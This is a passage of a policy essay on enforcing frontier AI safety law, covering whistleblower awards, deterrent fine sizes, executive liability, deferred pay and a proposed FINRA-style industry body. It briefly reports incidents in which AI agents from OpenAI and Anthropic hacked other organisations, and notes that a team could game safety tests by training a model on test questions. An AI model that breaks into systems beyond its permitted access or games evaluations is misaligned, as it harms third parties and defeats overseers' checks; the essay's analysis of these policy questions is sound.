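If E is Kokotajlo's $2 million and the chance of losing it is 30%, the top of Beri and Baker's range for unjust dismissal, the expected loss is $600,000. If one tip in five leads to a fine and the whistleblower receives 30% of it, a $1 million fine gives an expected award of only $60,000. The fine would have to be $10 million for the expected award to equal the expected loss. Many people would report anyway for moral reasons, but the reward would hardly influence them.

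Fines that grow with each day of a violation would allow larger whistleblower awards. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, the Great American AI Act draft would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas state laws cap total liability at between $1 million and $3 million. Under the draft, a single violation lasting 30 days could lead to a $30 million fine, and an SEC-style award of 10 to 30 percent would be $3 million to $9 million.

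A legislature that won't raise the fines could instead pay fixed awards, say $3 million for exposing a serious breach, funded by a levy on developers. Fixed awards could also go to people who report a grave danger that breaks no law, where there is no fine to share. But an award should normally be smaller than the fine, as Beri and Baker point out in discussing percentage awards. Otherwise a company and an employee could stage a breach, pay a $1 million fine, collect a $3 million award and share the $2 million profit. A large developer would hardly risk prosecution for that sum, but a few dishonest employees might arrange a breach themselves, so the programme should refuse to pay anyone who planned the misconduct.

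Another way to narrow the gap is to reduce what the employee stands to lose. The federal bill offers double back pay but doesn't mention equity, and courts have disagreed about whether shares an employee has not yet earned count. Gitau and colleagues would add equity to the remedy. They would also let the government fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, or up to $500 million for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

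Some AI employees could already earn a large reward for whistleblowing. If a developer misleads investors about its safety tests in a way that matters to the share price, the SEC can penalise it beyond California's cap, and an employee who reports it can claim the usual 10% to 30% of the money collected. Because Anthropic is listed on the stock market, its staff have more company statements to check against the facts. These rewards don't cover reports of dangers that investors would consider immaterial.

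### People the protections miss

Outside evaluators may know things about a developer that few of its employees do, such as whether it reported only the flattering results of a test. But an evaluator who works for a separate nonprofit is neither an employee nor a contractor of the developer, so on a plain reading the federal bill would not protect them. SB 53 does not protect them either.

Whistleblower law in finance also covered too few people at first. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. Gitau and colleagues suggest that AI law should cover anyone a developer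 has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

Staff on work visas have a further reason to keep quiet, because losing their job can force them to leave the country. The same proposal would let them stay and work for up to two years at a time while their complaint is pending, so that they don't have to leave before it is decided.

A rule like 21F-17 would help people who don't know their rights. Under the federal bill, a company couldn't enforce a confidentiality agreement against a protected report, but it could still ask staff to sign one. Employees who believe the agreement binds them will keep silent, so no court will hear the case. A ban on the agreement itself would have prohibited OpenAI's exit terms before anyone had to risk $2 million over them.

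### Advice before disclosure

An employee who finds something alarming in a test result may not know whether it is dangerous or illegal, or whom to tell. Asking colleagues can start rumours, and asking outsiders may breach a contract. The stress can also impair judgment. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, half of whom developed problems such as panic attacks or insomnia.

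Gitau and colleagues recommend that an AI whistleblower office advise people before they decide whether to report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the nonprofit that published their proposals, already runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets an insider anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. The insider and the initiative choose the experts together. A safety tester could ask, for example, whether a particular method of testing for biological weapons risks is sound, without naming the company or the model.

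Such advice may also stop weak reports before they reach the government, saving investigators' time. But experts who can't see the confidential details may wrongly reassure someone. An official adviser legally allowed to see those details would be better for the hardest cases.

### False alarms, trade secrets and security

Rewards attract false tips as well as true ones. The SEC copes with thousands of useless tips a year because it treats every tip only as a lead, and investigators must find their own evidence before they penalise anyone. The danger is that investigators will uphold false tips, because companies that expect fines however they behave have less reason to behave well.

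Mistaken findings are harder to avoid when the evidence is a matter of judgment. Suppose an office receives 1,000 tips, of which 50 are true. If it upholds 80% of the true tips and 2% of the false ones, it makes 40 correct findings and 19 wrong ones, so nearly a third of its findings are mistaken. The error rate would be much lower for claims that the office can settle by checking a company's logs. The office should therefore pay awards only for facts that it can confirm, and use warnings about a model's nature to decide where to send examiners.

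Developers also fear that staff will take trade secrets to a rival and call it whistleblowing. The federal bill limits this risk by protecting reports only to suitable people inside the company, government officials and Congress, not to journalists or campaign groups. A 2016 law already gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected breach of the law. This immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, so lawmakers who protect such reports should extend it to them.

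Gitau and colleagues would also protect whistleblowers who go public as a last resort, if official channels have failed, the danger is imminent and serious, or the whistleblower reasonably believes that reporting would be futile. This protection would not cover classified information. The futility condition is the hardest to defend, because a distrustful employee could claim it in almost any case. Public disclosure can also cause the harm it warns about, for example by showing how to get past a model's safeguards against biological weapons.

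Confidential reports carry a security risk as well. A whistleblower office would attract spies, as a government testing office would, and a leak could also expose its informants. Beri and Baker recommend strong computer security and anonymous tips. The office could also collect less information if whistleblowers told it only which record to look for, and an examiner with the right to enter the company read the record there.

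## Setting fines, personal liability and pay

A whistleblower or an examiner can expose a breach, but the company will repeat it if it still profits after paying the penalty. Fines therefore have to be large enough to make the breach unprofitable, and the people who made the decision may have to bear some of the loss.

### How large a fine has to be

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice: people do it if they expect to end up better off than by obeying. Suppose a company gains G from a breach, faces a probability p of punishment, and pays a fine F if punished. If it cares only about the average outcome, the fine deters it when

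pF > G, or F > G/p.

If a developer earns an extra $300 million by cutting its safety testing short and launching a month early, and the chance of getting caught and fined is 25%, the fine has to exceed $1.2 billion for the expected cost to exceed the gain. With a fine of $1 million, the expected cost is $250,000, less than a tenth of 1% of the gain. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a developer with an assumed turnover of $50 billion a year. The expected cost would then be $375 million, $75 million more than the gain.

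Under this formula, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of detection, and it is cheaper because investigators cost money while a fine only transfers it. Becker saw that this would favour catching almost nobody and imposing ruinous fines on those who are caught, and noted that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. But people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the fine. People who start AI companies may well like risk, which would be a reason to spend on inspectors first.

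A company that gets caught can also lose customers and investors. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) estimated that American companies punished for false accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so damage to their reputations cost them almost nothing extra. Polluters mostly harm people who are not their customers or investors, and a badly tested AI model might do the same, so an AI regulator shouldn't count on reputational losses to add to its fines.

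### How often companies get caught

The 25% in the example is an assumption, but it is close to the best evidence from finance. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much misconduct at large American companies normally stays hidden.

When Andersen collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for other scandals like Enron. The clients hadn't foreseen this scrutiny, so they couldn't have behaved better in advance. The researchers counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, at 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies.

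Their figures imply about 14 corrections of misstated accounts per 100 former Andersen clients and about 5 per 100 other companies, excluding clerical errors. If misstatements were equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny exposed all of them at Andersen's clients, ordinary scrutiny exposes about a third (5 in 14). Pooling this measure with one based on frauds that auditors uncovered gave a best estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

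There is little sign that Andersen's clients simply cheated more than other companies. On eight measures they looked no worse in the three years before the scandal, and between 2004 and 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, there was no clear difference between the groups. If the scrutiny missed some misconduct at Andersen's clients, the true detection rate is below a third. Broader measures, such as all securities fraud, gave rates of about half, though Dyck and colleagues think these rates are more likely to be too high. In most of the cases, the company settled the allegations, so nobody proved intent.

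If only one-third of violations are detected, a fine must be three times the gain to deter them, or $900 million in the example. Skipped safety tests are probably detected less often than that, because hardly anyone makes money by finding them the way short sellers and class-action lawyers do by finding false accounts.

### What the AI laws allow

The table gives the maximum fines in the three enacted laws. Its sources are the text of SB 53 in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025); the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act amendment; and the European Commission's *Article 101*.

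| Law | Maximum fine | What it punishes | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Missing documents, false statements about catastrophic risk, unreported incidents, breaking the company's own safety framework | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Largely the same | State attorney general |
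| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent breaches; refusing information or access to a model; misleading answers | European Commission |

With a 25% chance of detection, California would need to prove 1,200 separate violations of SB 53 for the fines to outweigh the $300 million gain. New York's new oversight office can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. At that rate, the charges would take more than 800 years to reach $300 million.

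Amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York made similar cuts, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Even the original fines would have been far too small to deter the breach in the example.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to the cost of the model's computing power. The maximum would have been 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that used $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $100 million and $300 million.

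The European fine is the only one that grows with the company, but it uses the previous year's turnover. If a developer's turnover rises from $10 billion to $50 billion in a year, the cap is $300 million, and the expected cost at a 25% chance is $75 million. Regulators also rarely ask for the maximum. Take the developer with $50 billion in turnover in both years, and suppose that a third of breaches come to light, half of those lead to a fine, and the typical fine is half the maximum. The expected cost is then

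1/3 × 1/2 × $750 million = $125 million,

which is well below the gain.

### Cases so far

No developer appears to have paid a fine under any of the three laws yet. In October, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the incidents in which their agents hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and might open formal proceedings that month or in January. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). But the Commission can also fine a company for a misleading answer, so the requests may have some force while that dispute continues.

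California moved faster. In August, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and in late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). He sued in mid-November, accusing OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

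The suit calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old and general claim against conduct that harms the community. SB 53 adds to companies' duties under other laws without replacing them, so its $1 million cap doesn't limit what a court may order on such a claim. In 2019, three manufacturers agreed to pay $305 million in a California nuisance case over lead paint. General law may therefore pose a greater risk to developers than the laws written for them, though its effects are much harder to predict.

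### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Shareholders bear a company's fine, while the people who broke the rules may already have collected their bonuses. At the American bank Wells Fargo, pay and targets led to fraud on a very large scale.

The bank wanted every household to hold eight of its products, under the slogan "Eight is great". Branch staff had sales quotas, and their bonuses and often their jobs depended on meeting them. Many opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Some forged signatures, invented email addresses or moved customers' money between accounts to make the new ones look genuine. By 2017 the bank had counted up to 3.5 million accounts that might be unauthorised. It had dismissed about 5,300 people for such conduct over five years, but it kept the quotas until October 2016.

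The accounts brought in only millions of dollars in fees. They were more valuable to the bank for raising the number of products it sold per customer, which it presented to investors as evidence of growth. This is Holmström and Milgrom's problem again, made worse because employees could raise the measure by cheating. An AI developer could create the same problem by paying a team for good scores on safety tests, since the team could train the model on the test questions.

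Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties in 2016 and $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal investigations. Its board also took back about $69 million from John Stumpf, the chief executive, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches. In 2020 the OCC fined Stumpf $17.5 million and banned him from banking. Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received probation. The Los Angeles Times had described the quotas and false accounts almost ten years earlier.

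### Making named managers responsible

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had often escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, makes those defences harder to use:

1. Regulators must approve each person who takes one of a bank's top jobs.
2. The bank writes down what each of them is responsible for, and draws a map to show that the responsibilities leave no gaps.
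3. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but they have to show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

The original plan would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but the Treasury announced in October 2015 that it would drop this requirement.

A case at the bank TSB resembles the AI example. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that wasn't ready, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not getting enough assurance from the main supplier that it was ready. The regulators didn't need to show that Abarca had lied or wanted the launch to fail. His fine was small, though, and came five years after the failed move.

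The evidence that the regime changes behaviour is weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the bank regulators, about 95% of firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' conduct, but firms have little reason to tell their regulator otherwise.

A historical study is more persuasive about personal liability in general. In nineteenth-century New England, creditors of a failed banker could seize property that his wife had brought to the marriage. New state laws then protected such property, but only for couples who married afterwards. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks according to when their managers had married. Managers who had married under the new laws, and so had less to lose, borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was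 strongest where the wife came from a rich family. However, those bankers risked losing a household's wealth, which is a much larger penalty than Abarca's fine.

A frontier developer could make one executive responsible for dangerous-capability tests, another for the network restrictions around its agents, and another for incident reports. After a break-in, investigators would know whose decisions to examine. But if the head of safety were liable while the chief executive set the launch date, the head of safety would be a convenient scapegoat, and good candidates would refuse the job. The named person therefore needs the power to stop a launch.

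### Paying bonuses late and taking them back

Deferring pay lets a firm withhold it if misconduct comes to light. A bank might award a bonus now, pay it over several years, and cancel the unpaid part if an investigation finds a breach. Clawback recovers money the person has already received.

Under an SEC rule that took 12 years to write, companies listed in the United States must recover some executive pay if they correct a material error in their accounts. The rule covers the previous three financial years, and the company doesn't have to show that the executive was at fault. If an executive received a $2 million bonus based on reported profits, and the corrected profits would have earned only $1.2 million, the executive must return $800,000.

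Clawback can shift misconduct into other forms as well as reduce it. Chan, Chen and colleagues studied American companies that adopted clawback policies. In a 2012 paper, they found that the companies later had to correct their accounts less often. In a 2015 paper, *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, they found that managers had turned to other ways of raising reported profits, such as cutting research spending, which auditors would not call an error. The total amount of manipulation did not fall. Because the companies adopted clawback voluntarily, they may have differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

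Longer deferral isn't always better either. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) finds in a theoretical model that moderate delays can make bank managers more careful, but very long ones backfire because the bank redesigns the rest of the pay package. Competition between countries also limits deferral. In 2025, Britain cut the minimum time its most senior bankers must wait for part of their bonuses from seven years to four, partly to help London compete.

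### Shares in an AI company

AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares, which gain value if investors expect more capable models. The evidence is mixed on whether shares and options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) encourage misconduct. *Why Do Corporate Managers Misstate Financial Statements?* (Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson, 2007) found that false accounts were much more likely when the chief executive held valuable options. Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010) matched companies more closely and found no such link with chief executives' equity incentives in general.

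It matters a great deal when people can sell their shares. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of a developer worth $500 billion, and an early launch excites investors and raises its value by 4%. The company is then worth $20 billion more, and the executive's stake $20 million more. If the chance of detection is 25%, a fine would have to exceed $80 billion to outweigh the shareholders' gain. The price may fall back if the truth comes out, but an executive who has already sold will lose nothing from the fall.

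The SEC's clawback rule wouldn't help, because it applies only when a company has to correct its accounts, and a false claim about a safety test usually doesn't make the accounts wrong. The rule also excludes shares that people receive just for staying at the company, a common form of pay in AI. Lawmakers could instead require senior staff to keep most of their shares for, say, four years, and to forfeit some if a regulator finds that they took part in a breach or failed to prevent one. Unlike a fixed fine, the sum at risk would then rise with the company's value.

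Safety testers' pay needs separate treatment. A tester whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date may still own $1 million in shares that will rise if the launch goes well. A developer could pay its testers more in cash, or make them hold their shares long enough that a later scandal would cost them more than a delay. Anthropic's shares jumped on the day it announced a delay, which suggests that investors don't always reward speed, but testers shouldn't have to guess how the market will react.

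### Where deterrence stops working

Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so no fine can make a developer worth $100 billion take full account of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The developer has reason to spend only a hundredth of what society should spend on preventing the accident. The threat of prison can add to the deterrent when a company has no more money to lose, but Britain made it a crime in 2016 to recklessly cause a bank to fail, and prosecutors brought no case in the first nine years.

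Penalties cannot undo an epidemic or recover a model that thieves have copied, so they are useful only if people expect them and change their behaviour beforehand.

Some executives may think that the race will be over before any case ends. If an executive believes there is a probability q that the company will by then be too rich or powerful for the fine to matter, the condition becomes

(1 − q)pF > G.

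With q at 50%, the fine in the first example has to double to $2.4 billion. No fine can deter an executive who is certain of winning. The gap between offence and penalty at TSB and Wells Fargo makes such beliefs easier to hold.

Governments may also be unwilling to damage a company they regard as strategic. In 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted serious failures in its controls against money laundering and paid $1.9 billion, but American prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges. A 2016 report by Republican staff of a House committee found that Justice Department leaders had overruled colleagues who wanted to prosecute, out of concern for the financial system. A government that depends on a developer's models for defence, or fears falling behind China, would have similar doubts about prosecuting it.

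Raising the maximum fine can weaken deterrence if it makes officials more reluctant to punish. If a tenfold increase, from $1.5 billion to $15 billion, cuts the chance of punishment from 25% to 2%, the expected fine drops from $375 million to $300 million.

### Penalties before anyone is hurt

Regulators can avoid several of these problems by punishing companies for skipping required procedures rather than for causing disasters. SB 53 already lets California fine a developer that violates its own safety framework, even if no harm results. American authorities similarly punished TD Bank for inadequate monitoring.

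A procedural breach is easier to prove and usually gains the company less. Suppose a developer skips a required two-week test and gains $140 million, at the same $10 million a day as before. If examiners check the test logs before every launch and catch nine in ten such breaches, a fine of about $156 million is enough. A company can pay that and survive, so officials have less reason to hesitate to impose it.

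The regulator could also penalize an offender by delaying its next launch. Even a company that expects to be rich soon would feel this penalty, because it would lose time while still competing for the lead. By Becker's condition, a developer that gained a month by cheating should wait more than four months if the chance of detection is 25%. If the chance is 90%, five weeks would be enough. The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo's growth worked in a similar way, since the bank could not pay to have it lifted and had to fix its controls first.

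Penalties for failing to follow procedures don't address dangers that nobody thought to test for, and they encourage companies to treat the procedures as a formality. Under SB 53, the developer writes its own procedures, so it can avoid most of these fines by promising less.

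## Industry self-regulation under government supervision

Under SB 53, each developer writes its own safety procedures, and the state can punish it for breaking them. American stockbrokers write many of their rules through a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that they all have to join, and a government agency can reject or rewrite those rules. During 2026 several AI executives came to favour an SRO for AI, but by September three of their companies were planning one without a supervising government agency.

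### How FINRA polices brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, with the SEC as its supervisor. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes the arrangement, which works roughly like this:

1. A brokerage firm has to join FINRA before it can trade securities for the public. If FINRA expels it, it has to leave the business.
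2. Industry fees pay for a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.
3. FINRA drafts rules on matters such as record-keeping, staff supervision and the treatment of customers. A major change needs public consultation and the SEC's approval. A minor one takes effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it.
4. Examiners inspect the firms and investigate suspected breaches.
5. A panel, usually one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, can fine, suspend or permanently bar an offender.
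6. The offender can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who have no material business ties to its member firms, and 10 from the industry. The SEC can change FINRA's rules itself and bring cases against brokers whom FINRA leaves alone. It rarely changes a rule, but brokers know it might if they write weak ones.

### Why so many offenders stay in the business

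In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) followed about 1.2 million American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015, using records that FINRA publishes. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a regulator's penalty. At some of the largest firms, more than 15% did. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of offenders lost their jobs, but 44% of those found work in the industry again within a year, often at firms with more offenders than usual.

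A settled complaint doesn't prove guilt, and the study mostly measures how employers reacted. Still, FINRA held all these records and could bar brokers, yet it let most of them keep working. Since 2022 it has been able to make firms with unusually bad records set money aside for possible claims, which is a milder remedy than removing the brokers. An AI body would find exclusion harder still, because expelling one of six frontier developers could disrupt millions of businesses, whereas few customers notice when FINRA expels one of 3,000 firms.

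FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, also failed to stop misconduct that suited much of the industry. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $10⅛, for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. This kept the gap between the buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more when it could have been 12.5 cents. Somebody who bought and later sold 1,000 shares paid up to $125 extra. The SEC censured the NASD in 1996 for failing to police its dealers and required more public representation on its board.

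A government supervisor can fail too. FINRA and the SEC both missed Bernard Madoff's enormous investment fraud, although the SEC had received detailed warnings for years.

### The electricity grid before and after 2005

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the rules that keep the power grid stable. For almost 40 years, power companies followed them voluntarily. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees and shut down. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. Investigators from the two countries found that companies had broken several of NERC's rules. Their first recommendation was to make the rules compulsory, with penalties for violations.

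In 2005, Congress made the electric grid's reliability standards mandatory and put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in charge of approving them. The 2003 blackout had shown that companies broke the rules when nobody could punish them, even though they had a strong shared interest in a working grid and a respected body to write the rules. One blackout can't show how much compulsion has helped since.

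### From an April essay to a Standards Authority

Mark Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April 2026. Thomas argued that a careful developer loses customers and investors to careless ones, and that compulsory membership would remove this disadvantage. The Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association of leading developers, could become the new body. An older essay, CEPA's *A high voltage vision to regulate AI*, argued that Republicans and industry lobbyists would block a new federal agency but might accept self-regulation.

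In June Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation, and Google's followed the FINRA model. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

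Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, for a body that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan. It was still unclear how the body would test models or who would pay for it, according to the report, which appeared in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

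The plan then stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese account of the same events, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

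OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would set it up without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and it doesn't appear to have launched by early December.

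As 李 describes the plan, the Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its founders hadn't decided whether it should test models itself or leave that to CAISI, the government's testing centre. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was a possible scientific adviser. If she advised a body that the developers run, METR's reviews of those developers would look less independent.

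### Thomas's design

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 30 July 2026) specifies much of what the other proposals leave vague. Every American developer with a model trained on 10²⁶ or more computing operations would have to join the self-regulatory body. This threshold is close to SB 53's and has the same weakness, so someone would need the power to demand companies' unpublished computing totals. The government supervisor would control the threshold, since members could set it to suit themselves, and would eventually replace it with a capability test.

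Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. In April Thomas gave every company a seat, but in the July version the companies elect the industry governors, which makes it harder for one company to push through a rule that hurts its rivals. A new independent governor would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. Thomas expects this to produce governors the industry respects, but it would also let the companies keep out anyone they expect to be strict.

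The supervisor would grow out of CAISI and stay in the Commerce Department. That department promotes business, but Thomas thinks an independent agency no longer offers much protection, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss such agencies' leaders at will. FERC can order NERC to propose a rule but can't impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate, whereas the SEC can change FINRA's rules directly. Thomas's supervisor could both demand a rule on a subject by a deadline and write one itself if the proposal was inadequate.

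Examiners would check a developer's work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if only the company's own staff used them. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, and the supervisor would handle long suspensions and large fines. A developer that disagreed could appeal to the body's board, then the supervisor, then a federal court.

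Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than the civil service can pay. Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the body before they could approve a test. The officers would form a committee that could report emerging risks directly to the board, as a NERC committee already does. A safety officer whose licence is valid at any developer can more easily refuse to approve a bad test, because an officer who loses their job for refusing could still work for another developer.

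The money would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power. Paying 200 staff $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, which a 0.1% levy on $200 billion of spending would cover. The levy would need to apply to computing that companies use themselves as well as computing they sell. Otherwise Anthropic would pay it on the capacity it rents from Google, while Google would pay nothing on the capacity it uses itself.

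### When six companies judge one another

Critics worry first about capture, in which the industry comes to control its regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to borrowers paying the agencies that rate their credit. It also warns that a majority of public governors can weaken over time as those governors acquire conflicts of interest. It proposes using money from outside the industry to fund the definition of "safe" and spending the companies' money only on shared testing tools. Thomas replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would at least publish its proposals and take comments. That is an improvement only if private lobbying shrinks, and companies could easily continue it while also working through the formal body.

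Thomas also argues that members will want strict enforcement because they want their rivals scrutinised. This is true of any single case but may not hold over many. Suppose a rule blocks a developer's release for a month, at a cost of $300 million, and its five rivals gain $200 million between them, or $40 million each. Each rival would want the rule enforced. But if all six companies break it equally often, then over six breaches each loses $300 million from its own case and gains $200 million (5 × $40 million) from the others'. Each would be $100 million better off if they all quietly ignored one another's breaches.

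Six companies can keep such an understanding far more easily than 3,000 brokers can, and Nasdaq's dealers apparently kept a similar one even though there were many more than six of them. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so the six votes might not all be independent. But Thomas points out that the government can watch a dozen companies much more closely than thousands, among which somebody like Madoff can hide. Countering collusion therefore takes a supervisor that can act against a developer when the body won't, and independent governors whom the companies can't veto.

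Small developers worry about rules that only large ones can afford. A $20 million testing bill adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 40% to a $50 million one. A high membership threshold solves most of this problem, and Thomas argues that compliance costs hardly matter to developers that can already afford frontier training.

Open-weight developers have a harder problem because they publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run, so they can't monitor every user or withdraw a dangerous model. A body run by companies that sell access to closed models could write a reasonable-sounding rule requiring both. Thomas would therefore leave open-weight rules to the supervisor, which could keep a register of approved models and pay for the tests. Foreign developers would follow the rules but have no vote. The Standards Authority has no supervisor to set open-weight rules,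 and 李 reports that it would probably leave Meta and many open-source developers out of its first round of evaluations. Those developers would escape its rules for now but could later have to follow rules their competitors wrote.

Companies have misused safety standards against competitors before. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a boiler safety code written by an engineering society. An executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on one of the society's committees and helped draft a letter, in the society's name, suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe. The leading maker's sales staff used the letter against the competitor, and the Supreme Court held the society liable.

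### How much power Congress can hand over

American courts let private bodies help regulate an industry only if a government agency keeps control. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the case, because expulsion would put the firm out of business. Blocking an AI company's main model could do similar damage.

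The law professor Kevin Frazier sees serious reasons to delegate to private experts, among them that the government knows less than the developers and that other countries might trust an independent tester more than an American agency. But Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) also quotes his warning that such self-regulation has repeatedly failed and run into constitutional barriers.

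*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market campaign group, goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, because its staff enforce federal law without being appointed as the Constitution requires for officers of the United States. The court in *Alpine* stopped well short of that conclusion. If a later court accepted it, Thomas's design would be vulnerable, especially the independence Thomas wants for the body, because only its own board could remove its members, which would protect them from the president. By contrast, the SEC could dismiss four of the five members of the audit regulator PCAOB because it appoints them.

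The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that such a body would stay private for long. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted stock exchanges to take the lead while the government held its enforcement power in reserve. Congress strengthened the SEC in 1975 because of gaps in the exchanges' performance, and the SEC now approves rules and reviews penalties that the industry once handled alone. Courts require this control before they will allow a private body to use the force of law, but each added approval and appeal makes the body more like the agency it was supposed to replace.

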